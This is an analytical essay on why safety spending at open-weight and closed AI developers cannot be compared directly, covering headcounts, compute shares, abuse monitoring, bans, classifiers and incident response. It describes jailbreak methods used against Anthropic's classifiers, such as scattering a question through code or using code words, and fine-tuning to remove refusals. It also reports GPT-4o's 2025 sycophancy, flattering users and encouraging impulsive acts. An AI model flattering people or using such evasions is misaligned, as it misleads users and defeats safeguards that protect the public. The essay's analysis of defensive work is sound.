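# Why the safety budgets of open-weight and closed AI developers cannot be compared directly

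## Two ways to release a model and what counts as a safety budget

Developers of large AI models release them in one of two ways. Some keep the model on their own servers and let people use it through an app or over the internet. Others publish the model as files that anyone can download. A developer can watch how people use a model on its own servers and step in when something goes wrong, but it can't do this for copies that other people run, so a developer that publishes its model has to put more of its effort into the model before publication. The two groups therefore spend money on different safety work, and a comparison of their safety teams can confuse how much each developer cares about safety with how it chose to release its model.

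### Weights, downloads and requests

Companies either publish or withhold a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines weights as the mathematical parameters a model uses to process inputs and generate outputs. Training sets their values. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has nearly 3 trillion, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without further help from the developer.

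Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed partner. When a programmer asks a closed model for help with code, the question goes to a data centre, where the company's computers run the model and send back an answer. The programmer never holds the weights. The company can read the question, refuse it, keep a record of it, close the programmer's account, or quickly replace the model with a corrected one.

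If the model is open-weight, the programmer can copy the weights to a private machine and ask the same question there without the developer knowing. Meta reports that two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each are enough to hold all of Muse Spark Open, though larger models need more. The programmer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. A hospital might do this to adapt a model to medical notes, but someone with worse intentions can use the same method to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

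Publishing a model's weights is hard to undo. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier for casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can pass it on. An open-weight developer can also publish a better version but cannot make people install it, whereas the operator of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once.

Real releases fall along a range. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to unrestricted releases of weights, training data and code. One intermediate level that matters for safety costs is fine-tuning through a programming interface (API), which some companies offer for their closed models. It lets customers change how a model behaves without having its weights.

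"Open-weight" also does not mean "open source", although people often use the terms interchangeably. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Many also carry licence conditions. The licence for Muse Spark Open, described in Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), includes an acceptable-use policy and requires companies with more than $20 million a month in revenue to negotiate separate terms. Such a licence gives Meta grounds to sue but no way to see how people use downloaded copies. Lambert expects many users to ignore it and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

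### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Amazon (2026) announced an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December and compared it with the main alternatives. The open-weight models it lists include Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, Mistral Large 4 from the French company Mistral, Muse Spark Open, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and Beam from the American start-up Reflection. The closed models it lists are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 is also closed. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 to the open-weight group and notes that most of the capable models in it are Chinese.

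Strictly, "open-weight" describes a model, not a company. Meta published Muse Spark Open days after unveiling Muse Wonder, a more capable family of models that it keeps closed. OpenAI, whose leading models are all closed, published the weights of two smaller ones, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. "Open-weight developer" is shorthand for a company that publishes the weights of its main models. The term fits Moonshot or Z.ai well but Meta only in part, and a single safety budget for all of Meta would cover both open and closed models.

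The open-weight models are close enough in capability to the best closed models for their safety to matter. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests, and open-weight models held the next four. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. An open-weight developer can therefore hardly justify a small safety team by arguing that its models are too weak to do harm.

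### Open-weight developers that also run a service

Many open-weight developers, including Moonshot, also have a hosted service, meaning an app or programming interface (API) through which they run the model for users. According to its launch post on Kimi, its product site, Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available on 23 October 2026 through its apps, coding tool and API, and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face. For nearly two weeks, Kimi K3.1 Pro was in practice a closed model, and Moonshot had every means of control that Anthropic or OpenAI has. Since publishing the weights, it has had those means only for its own service, not for copies that run elsewhere.

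Z.ai used this kind of interval deliberately. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recount how the company, citing the risk of misuse, first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and opened its API, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. (Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.ai; the others are at Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety and governance.)

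The company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers may not be the one that built it. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon serves Ergo through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, and also offers the weights for download. For Muse Spark Open, Meta points users to outside firms such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq. Customers of these firms send requests to a server, as Claude users do, but the firm running the model can monitor those requests, while Meta cannot.

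This sort of use is common. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, were open-weight. OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who runs a model privately, so they don't measure what share of all use goes through servers, but they do show that a good deal of open-weight use passes through a company that could monitor it. A developer that releases a model openly is therefore still responsible for monitoring its own service, though not downloaded copies.

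### What a safety budget contains

A safety budget is what a company spends on making its models less likely to cause harm. It consists of pay for safety staff, computing power for safety training and tests, and contracts with outsiders such as auditors and specialist testers. Published team sizes reflect at most the spending on staff.

No accounting standard defines which work belongs in a safety budget, so each developer decides for itself what to count. A new American rule requires companies to break down the expenses in their income statements, but safety is not one of the categories. Deloitte's *FASB Issues Final Standard on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)* lists them: purchases of inventory, employee compensation, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets, and the depletion of resources such as oil and gas. The breakdown applies separately to each relevant expense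 line, such as research and development. If a company counts its safety researchers under research and development, their salaries are included in one figure for the pay of everyone in that line, and the wear on the chips that run safety tests is included in one figure for depreciation. The rule applies only to public companies and, according to EY (2024), only to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026.

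Even an honest developer would find it hard to separate safety work from other work. Constantin reports that on Moonshot's own stress test, the share of false claims in answers fell from 23.4% for Kimi K3 to 8.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Bengio and colleagues treat unreliable output as one of the risks of AI, so the work behind that improvement would count as safety work, but a company could just as reasonably call it product quality. Counting safety staff is hard for the same reason. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because it was going to publish the weights. A headcount of the safety team would include the engineers who did this only if they belonged to that team and not to the general training team, although the work is identical.

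### Three kinds of safety work

Sorting the spending by how each piece of work depends on the release method is more useful and gives three groups.

Operating safety work requires control of the running model. A company can notice that a customer keeps asking for help writing ransomware, and close the account, only because the requests pass through its servers. Tse and colleagues reviewed an earlier risk framework for advanced AI in general to find measures that assume this kind of control. For models of intermediate risk they found three, none of which can be applied to a downloaded copy: checks on who the users are, restrictions on what goes into and comes out of the API, and oversight of where and how customers deploy the model.

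The common core is the work that both kinds of developer can do whatever their release method. One example is testing, before release, whether a model gives a novice useful help in making a biological weapon. The question and most of the methods for answering it are the same whether the model will run on the company's servers or on a stranger's. Bengio and colleagues hold that open-weight developers should apply the established risk assessments that closed developers use, and add further tests. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act, as Tse and colleagues summarise it, calls for providers of openly licensed models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, attack them in tests, report serious incidents and maintain their cybersecurity. Release method therefore does not explain why an open-weight developer would spend very little on this core.

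The remaining work is needed mainly for open release. The clearest example is a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which the developer retrains its own model for harmful tasks to learn what a capable attacker could get from the weights. OpenAI ran this test before it released the gpt-oss models and reported that the retrained versions did not reach the level it classes as high capability. The test is less pressing for GPT-6 Astra because no outsider holds its weights. But Tse and colleagues note that customers who can fine-tune a closed model can also override its safeguards, so companies that offer fine-tuning face a milder version of the problem.

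The group a technique belongs to sometimes depends on why a developer uses it. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin reports that on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released model solved 81%. A closed developer could filter its data in the same way, but it could also leave the knowledge in and block dangerous requests at the server. Moonshot could not block requests to downloaded copies, so in its case the filtering counts as an expense of open release. A safety budget will not show the whole expense, because the filtering also made the model worse at a skill some customers would pay for. The filtered model was still much more capable than Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3% of the same tasks.

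The sorting can be written as simple arithmetic. Let *C* stand for spending on the common core, *O* for operating safety work, and *R* for the work that only open release calls for. A closed developer spends roughly *C* + *O*. An open-weight developer spends *C* + *O* + *R*, where its *O* covers only its own hosted service and is zero if it has none. The gap between the two totals is then:

(*C* closed − *C* open) + (*O* closed − *O* open) − *R*

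A published total does not show how spending is divided. A large gap can arise even when both developers spend the same on the core, if the closed developer has far more use to monitor. It can also arise because the open-weight developer neglects the core. Two developers with identical totals may still differ, since heavy spending on *R* or on a popular hosted service can hide low spending on the core.

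A smaller safety team at an open-weight developer may reflect underinvestment or a different cost structure. If total safety budgets cannot show which, what would a fair comparison measure?

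## What published safety headcounts and spending figures include

Companies and outside observers have published a few figures on safety work, which consist of counts of safety staff, one company's estimate of the computing power it gives to safety, some grant budgets, and a tally of research papers. The people who compiled them defined safety work differently, and only some of the figures include operating safety work.

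### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an independent nonprofit, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI companies. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Team size is not one of the indicators, but the institute asks about it in a survey it sends to the companies to fill gaps in the public record.

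The survey question concerns teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research". The institute's examples include mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and evaluating dangerous capabilities. The institute asks companies to give each team's name, mission and approximate number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working time, and to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research.

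The headcount includes only researchers and research engineers, each counted once under their main team. It leaves out lawyers who write acceptable-use rules and investigators who look into suspicious accounts, unless the company classes them as technical staff. It also excludes part-time safety work by people on other teams, which a strict full-time-equivalent count would include. Outsourced work is omitted too. Google DeepMind told the institute that it pays outside testers, and OpenAI gives its testers credits to use its models. A company that ran the same tests in-house would report more staff.

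It is unclear whether the daily running of safeguards counts. The question is about research, which suggests that it doesn't, but the institute's examples of immediate product safety include safety classifiers, which are programs that flag dangerous requests or answers. The same team may well design a classifier, which is research, and run it on live traffic, which is operating work. A company that lists the team will count everyone in it.

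### What the companies answered

Three companies answered the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), but only xAI, the developer of Grok, gave staff numbers. It reported three people on a team that worked on fundamental research, safety classifiers and preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and one more person on product safety. Zhipu (now Z.ai) said the information was confidential. OpenAI said it had multiple teams but did not give their sizes. The institute nonetheless advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity".

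xAI's total of four covers at least some work on safeguards for its own service, and it comes from a company whose flagship model was closed. Control of the running model gives a developer more safety work that it could do, but the developer still has to hire people to do it.

Z.ai has since given the Future of Life Institute two headcounts. In the December 2025 edition, it reported "20~30" people across three teams, for evaluation, safety and post-training, but preferred not to describe the teams' work. In the July 2026 edition, it reported "10+" people in a Safety Center that works on jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and an "online safety controller".

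Z.ai's two answers cover different teams, so the apparent drop of half or more in its safety staff may not be a real cut. The earlier number includes post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Much of that work has little to do with safety, so the number probably includes people who mostly worked on other things. The later number leaves out post-training, and also evaluation, unless the Safety Center has absorbed that team. "10+" is also only a minimum, so the team could have 11 people or 40.

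The later number almost certainly includes staff who do operating work. An online controller needs a running service to act on, so at least some of the Safety Center's staff must be working on Z.ai's own apps and API. Z.ai also told the Future of Life Institute that it has a 24-hour duty roster for safety incidents and has tested rolling back a model worldwide within 12 hours. Such a rollback reaches only the servers Z.ai controls. Z.ai did not say whether the people on the roster belong to the Safety Center. Well under ten of the Center's staff could be doing common-core work or preparing models for open release, though Z.ai may have others doing so elsewhere.

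Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named their safety teams in 2026 without giving sizes, and the published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind. The names suggest what each company counts as safety work. Anthropic's list includes alignment science, interpretability, a "frontier red team" that tests its models for dangerous abilities, and safeguards. For safeguards, Anthropic links to both a research team and an account of how it builds protections for Claude, so a headcount based on this list would probably include some operational work.

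OpenAI's list is mostly research and testing, such as interpretability, dangerous capability evaluations and work against scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own aims). It includes no team that investigates misuse, although the institute credits OpenAI with regular reports on malicious uses it has disrupted. Some staff must do that work, and a count of the teams on the list could miss them. Meta named a team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment, and another for AI security.

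Four of the nine companies did not answer the 2026 survey: xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. All but xAI are open-weight developers, so the only staffing answers from companies with a leading open-weight model are those of Z.ai and Meta. Alibaba might have found the staffing question hard to answer, because the institute describes the company's safety strategy as covering both the team behind the Qwen models and Alibaba's security team, which presumably protects much else besides AI. The institute found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" at xAI, but it had less evidence to go on because xAI did not return the survey.

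None of these three editions includes numbers from both a closed developer and an open-weight developer. Anyone who uses the Index to argue that open-weight developers employ fewer safety staff therefore needs another source for at least one side of the comparison.

### Counts by outside observers

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made what she calls a rough estimate of the number of people in "safety-oriented roles". She concluded that investment in them looked like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful models. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an online summary of the column, gives her count as about 373 people working full-time on safety, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

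Mentat says that the column does not disclose its counting method or define a safety role, and that alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. Technology companies usually call the staff who enforce rules on users "trust and safety", so much of the operating work would belong in that category. Including or excluding it could change the total a great deal.

Mentat cites a figure of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts OpenAI at 15 FTEs and Google DeepMind at 30, in a table limited to technical safety work. OpenAI may have hired many people between the two estimates, and the lower one may be too low, since outsiders can easily miss staff who split their time or rarely publish. Even so, a thirteenfold difference is hard to explain unless the two sources count different things as safety work. That difference is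 larger than most of the gaps between companies that such figures might be used to show.

The 3.4% also depends on the size of the whole workforce. A company that sells access to its models needs sales staff, customer support and engineers to keep the service running. A developer that publishes weights and leaves most of the hosting to others needs fewer of these staff. Ten safety staff at a company of 300 would be about 3.3%, nearly the same share as in Olson's count, though ten people can do far less than 373. Mentat mentions a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it did so while its safety teams stayed the same size, its percentage would fall by almost half.

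All four companies in Olson's count keep their main models closed. Her estimate therefore supports a complaint about priorities at closed developers, but it doesn't show how they compare with Moonshot or Z.ai. That comparison would require applying the same counting rule to both groups.

Headcounts are also becoming a poorer guide to how much work gets done, because AI does more of it. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, relays Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI lists a project called "Automating Alignment" among its safety work. A team of ten may therefore get much more done in 2026 than in 2025, especially if it has access to a strong model and plenty of computing power.

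Monitoring relies even less on people. Anthropic monitors the AI agents that work inside the company. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of the agents' activity a week for further checks, and only about 50 reach a human reviewer. A headcount would include the few people who read those 50 transcripts but not the computing power used to find them.

### Computing power and grants

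Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of 17 September 2026 about computing power, proposes ways to track AI development and reports the company's own results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives the main figure, which is that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July.

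The 6% is a share of Anthropic's research and development computing, not of all its computing. Companies usually count the computing used to answer customers' requests separately from research and development. The classifiers that check those requests run alongside the models that answer them, so they are probably excluded from both the 6% and the total it is based on. EconoTimes gives no definition of safety work that would settle this or show whether monitoring Anthropic's internal agents counts.

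Whether a company counts classifiers as safety research could make a large difference to its reported safety share. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the disclosures. In its illustrative example, research to make models more capable takes 64% of a company's computing power, and all other research, including safety research, takes 4%. Classifiers used as safeguards are listed separately and take another 4%. Safety research therefore takes at most 4/68, or about 6%, of the computing power used for research. If the company counted its classifiers as safety research, that maximum would rise to 8/72, or about 11%, even though its work had not changed.

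No common rule prevents a company from choosing the more flattering number. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that any limit on computing power for capabilities work would need a standard definition that holds up even if companies relabel their activities. They would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than miss a real capabilities project, so reported safety shares would tend to be low under their approach. A company that voluntarily reports its own share has some incentive to count doubtful cases as safety work.

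According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that the 6% figure does not directly represent its overall safety effort, because safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model. The figure also covers only one week, and a large training run during that week would lower the percentage without any cut in safety work. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They could establish what the 6% includes, but a comparison would still require an open-weight developer to publish a figure on the same basis.

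The dollar amounts that OpenAI reported to the Future of Life Institute in 2026 are much larger but even harder to use. OpenAI's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has initially committed $25 billion to health and to technical solutions for "AI resilience". In March 2026 the foundation pledged to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year, with a core focus on AI resilience, which includes independent testing, industry standards and foundational safety research.

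OpenAI's answer does not divide the $25 billion between medicine and AI, so it gives no total for safety. The money is also for work in the wider world, whereas a safety budget ordinarily pays for work on the company's own models. The same is true of OpenAI's $2 million programme to fund independent research on AI and mental health. Neither amount shows how much OpenAI spends on monitoring its users or testing its next model. Comparing the foundation's $25 billion with Z.ai's Safety Center would mean comparing philanthropy, some of it medical, with a payroll.

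### Published research

Outsiders can count research papers more easily than staff or computing power. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to estimate how the safety share changed over time.

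The analysis acknowledges that its coverage is uneven. OpenAI's posts go back to 2016 and Anthropic's to 2021, but DeepMind's current index starts only in 2023. Other companies were left out because their publications are not collected as conveniently and because they were judged less important, so the analysis includes no open-weight developer to compare with the three. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so misjudging a single title could change the raw share for a year by about 17 percentage points, which is a good reason to fit a curve.

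More importantly, paper counts don't measure spending. A post may report a weekend's experiment or a year's work by twenty people. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best capabilities research secret and fewer reasons to hide safety research, so publications probably overstate safety's share of the work. Operating work hardly appears in publications. A new classifier design may lead to a paper, but running the classifier for a year and closing the accounts it catches usually will not.

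### How the boundary changes the meaning of a gap

The figures can be sorted by whether they include operating safety work. For several figures, this is inferred from the teams or activities that the source describes.

| Figure | Source | What it counts | Operating safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: 3 + 1 | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Technical staff in two teams | Probably some inside |
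| Z.ai: 20–30 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Evaluation, safety and post-training teams | Unclear |
| Z.ai: 10+ | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Technical staff in its Safety Center | Inside |
| About 373 people, or 3.4% | Olson, as reported by Mentat | "Safety-oriented roles" at four closed developers | Unclear |
| OpenAI: 15; Google DeepMind: 30 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Technical safety research staff | Mostly outside |
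| Anthropic: about 6% | EconoTimes | Share of research and development computing in one week | Unclear; customer-facing classifiers probably outside |
| OpenAI Foundation: $25 billion | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Commitment to health and AI resilience | Outside |
| Safety share of publications | *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* | Posts and papers, sorted by title | Outside, except research on safeguards |

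When a staff count leaves out operating work, the *O* terms drop out of the formula for the gap between a closed and an open-weight developer. What remains is:

(*C* closed − *C* open) − *R*

If both developers did the same amount of core safety work, the open-weight developer would report more safety researchers, because researchers do most of the extra work for open release, such as worst-case fine-tuning tests. So if a closed developer reports more researchers, the difference can't come from monitoring users and enforcing its rules. The closed developer most likely does more core work, though some of its researchers may also be designing safeguards for its own service.

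Suppose a closed developer reports 30 safety staff and an open-weight developer reports 10, two of whom prepare models for open release. If neither count includes operating staff, the closed developer has 30 people on the common core and the open-weight developer has eight, a difference of 22. If both counts include operating staff, 15 at the closed developer and three at the open-weight one, the core teams have 15 and five people. The difference is then ten, less than half as large, although the published totals are the same.

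Z.ai's "10+" should be compared using the calculation that includes operating staff. However, Z.ai has not published how many people in its Safety Center work on its live service, and no closed developer gave the institute a total in 2026 for comparison.

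## Safety work that requires control of the running model

Operating safety work, the *O* in the formulas above, consists mainly of monitoring for abuse, acting against accounts, filtering requests and answers with classifiers, and responding to incidents. All four depend on a server that the developer controls. Part of the cost rises with the number of requests and part with the number of users. The rest is the pay of staff who are on duty whether or not incidents occur.

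### Abuse monitoring

Monitoring starts with records of each request, in which the company can store the text, the account that sent it, the time and the network address. Misuse is rarely clear from a single request. A request to translate an affectionate message looks ordinary unless the same group of accounts also asks for daily reports on how much more money each recipient might pay. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes such a case, a romance scam very likely run from Cambodia. A few of the users had given their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer involved in the scam.

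An investigation can begin with an automated alert or an outside tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes one that started with a lead from WhatsApp, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one that started with AI-generated posts on social media.

An investigator then reads the account's history and looks for other accounts that behave similarly. In one case, OpenAI found a few accounts drafting emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. Their users wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China, not the traditional ones usual in Hong Kong. They were mostly active during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group that revealed itself more directly, by uploading a report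 on its own plans for avoiding detection on social media.

Once the company has enough evidence, it closes the accounts, improves its automated detection and, where appropriate, alerts other companies or the authorities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted this way between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and biological misuse.

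None of this is possible for a downloaded copy, because its requests never reach the developer. Whoever runs the copy may keep logs, but the developer can't read them. Tse and colleagues suggest some partial substitutes. A developer can study abuse on similar hosted services, watch for modified versions of its model posted publicly, and exchange warnings with other companies. It can also try to embed a watermark or fingerprint in the model, though these marks are harder to maintain when users can alter the weights. With such methods, a developer can learn what kinds of misuse to expect, but it can seldom identify the person responsible.

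The cost of automated scanning rises with the number of requests, while the cost of investigations depends more on how many investigators a company chooses to employ. If its user base doubles, a company can keep the same number of investigators, although they will probably miss more. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of more than 40 networks disrupted and publicly reported since February 2024, or about two a month. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. The number of published cases depends on what investigators had time to pursue and chose to publish, so it is a poor measure of how much misuse took place.

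Some monitoring protects the company as well as the public. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a campaign to "distil" the model behind ChatGPT, or use its answers to train another model. Anthropic also treats distillation as a form of misuse, alongside fraud and cyberattacks. Preventing distillation serves safety, since the new model may lack the original's safeguards, but it also protects the developer's business. Moonshot and Z.ai have much less reason to look for people copying their open models, because anyone can download them. A closed developer's safety budget may therefore include investigators whose work an open-weight developer hardly needs.

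### Account enforcement

Monitoring is of little use unless the company can act on what it finds. Anthropic (2025) says its systems can automatically modify a request that breaks the rules or steer the model away from a harmful answer. The company can also warn, suspend or ban the user, or restrict the account. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a parallel system for reports from users, so some cases come from outside automated detection.

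Enforcement requires a way to recognise the same user across requests, such as a login or a payment method. Even on a closed service, the link between an account and a person can be weak. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, but the groups it described in June had used VPNs to get in. Anthropic found that criminals had spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a stolen API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to the service. Blocking the key would stop the criminals, but it would also interrupt service for the customer who owned it.

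Running a downloaded copy requires no account. A developer could approve each person before they download the weights, an option Tse and colleagues discuss, but it could not take the file back from someone who later broke the rules.

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. The figures below come from its updates of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
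|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans fell by more than a third in early 2025 and rose almost eightfold in early 2026. These changes don't show how much the company cared about safety, because bans can also rise when a service gains users, when someone creates fake accounts in bulk, or when detection becomes more sensitive. The stated grounds for a ban also differ between years. The two 2026 updates include breaches of Anthropic's terms of service and its policy on supported regions among the grounds, whereas the 2025 updates mention only its usage policy. The 2026 totals may therefore include people banned only for connecting from an unsupported country.

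Closing an account automatically costs very little, but handling the complaints can be expensive. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals, the work would take about 33,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work for 32 people. Anthropic may well automate much of this, but the amount of work still depends on how many users it bans and how many of them object. The rise in successful appeals suggests that the company made more mistakes or became more willing to correct them.

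Anthropic compares files that users upload with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images, and it uses a classifier to look for new ones. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and 12,614 of them came from fingerprint matches. The work of checking and reporting grows with the number of people who upload files. When someone runs a model privately, the developer cannot check the files because they never leave that person's machine.

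### Input and output classifiers

Investigators usually find abuse after it has happened, whereas classifiers can stop a harmful answer before the user sees it. Classifiers therefore provide a second defence if a user gets past the model's training to refuse.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company built one such system. Its researchers first wrote a "constitution", a list of what the classifiers should allow, such as recipes for mustard, and what they should block, such as recipes for mustard gas. With Claude's help, the researchers turned the list into a large set of example requests and answers, translated them into other languages and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They then trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers.

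In a test of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Attackers found ways around Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Some scattered pieces of a harmful question through computer code and asked the model to reassemble them. Others told the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so the answer looked harmless on its own. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the company's response, an "exchange classifier" that reads the request and the answer together. It cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests by human attackers, but it needed 50% more computing power.

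Anthropic divided the screening into two stages to reduce the computation required. In the first stage, a simple calculation called a linear probe screens all traffic. It uses numbers the model has already produced internally while working on an answer to estimate whether the exchange is harmful, so it adds very little computation. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier for a final decision.

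*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a technical paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that its new classifier system adds about 1% to the computing needed to serve Claude Opus 4.0, a fortieth of what the paper's baseline exchange classifier needed. During a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak (a single method that works for many different harmful questions).

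For a company that spends $100 million a year on computing to answer its customers, the first system would add $23.7 million and the second about $1 million. Switching from the first to the second would cut spending on classifiers by about 96%. Anyone who judged the company by its safety budget would see a severe reduction, even though its customers would have better protection.

The cost of running classifiers rises with the number and length of requests, but the cost of developing and testing them does not. Anthropic recruited 339 people for a public test of the first system in February 2025. They spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes.

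A classifier works as a barrier only if every request passes through it and the company can withhold the answer. Someone running the model on a private machine can leave the classifier out. A company that hosts its model can also watch for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, investigate them and fix any weakness those users find. It cannot do this for private copies, because it does not see people's failed attempts.

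### Incident response

Sometimes the problem is in the model itself, and the company has to change or withdraw it for everyone. OpenAI had to do this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, too flattering. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version had liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for flattery and decided to go ahead. One likely cause of the flattery was a training change that rewarded the model for answers users had given a thumbs-up.

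OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with a user's messages. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything to receive these changes.

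To do this, OpenAI needed feedback from live users, a stored copy of the older model, and control of the system prompt and servers. It would have had none of these for downloaded copies of its open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A similar fault in gpt-oss-120b would have stayed in every downloaded copy until that copy's owner chose to replace it.

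Downloaded models have the advantage that their developers can't change them remotely, so a hospital that has tested one can keep using exactly that version. A hosted model can change while customers are using it. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. Some of what a hosted service spends on incident response therefore goes toward fixing problems that its own updates create.

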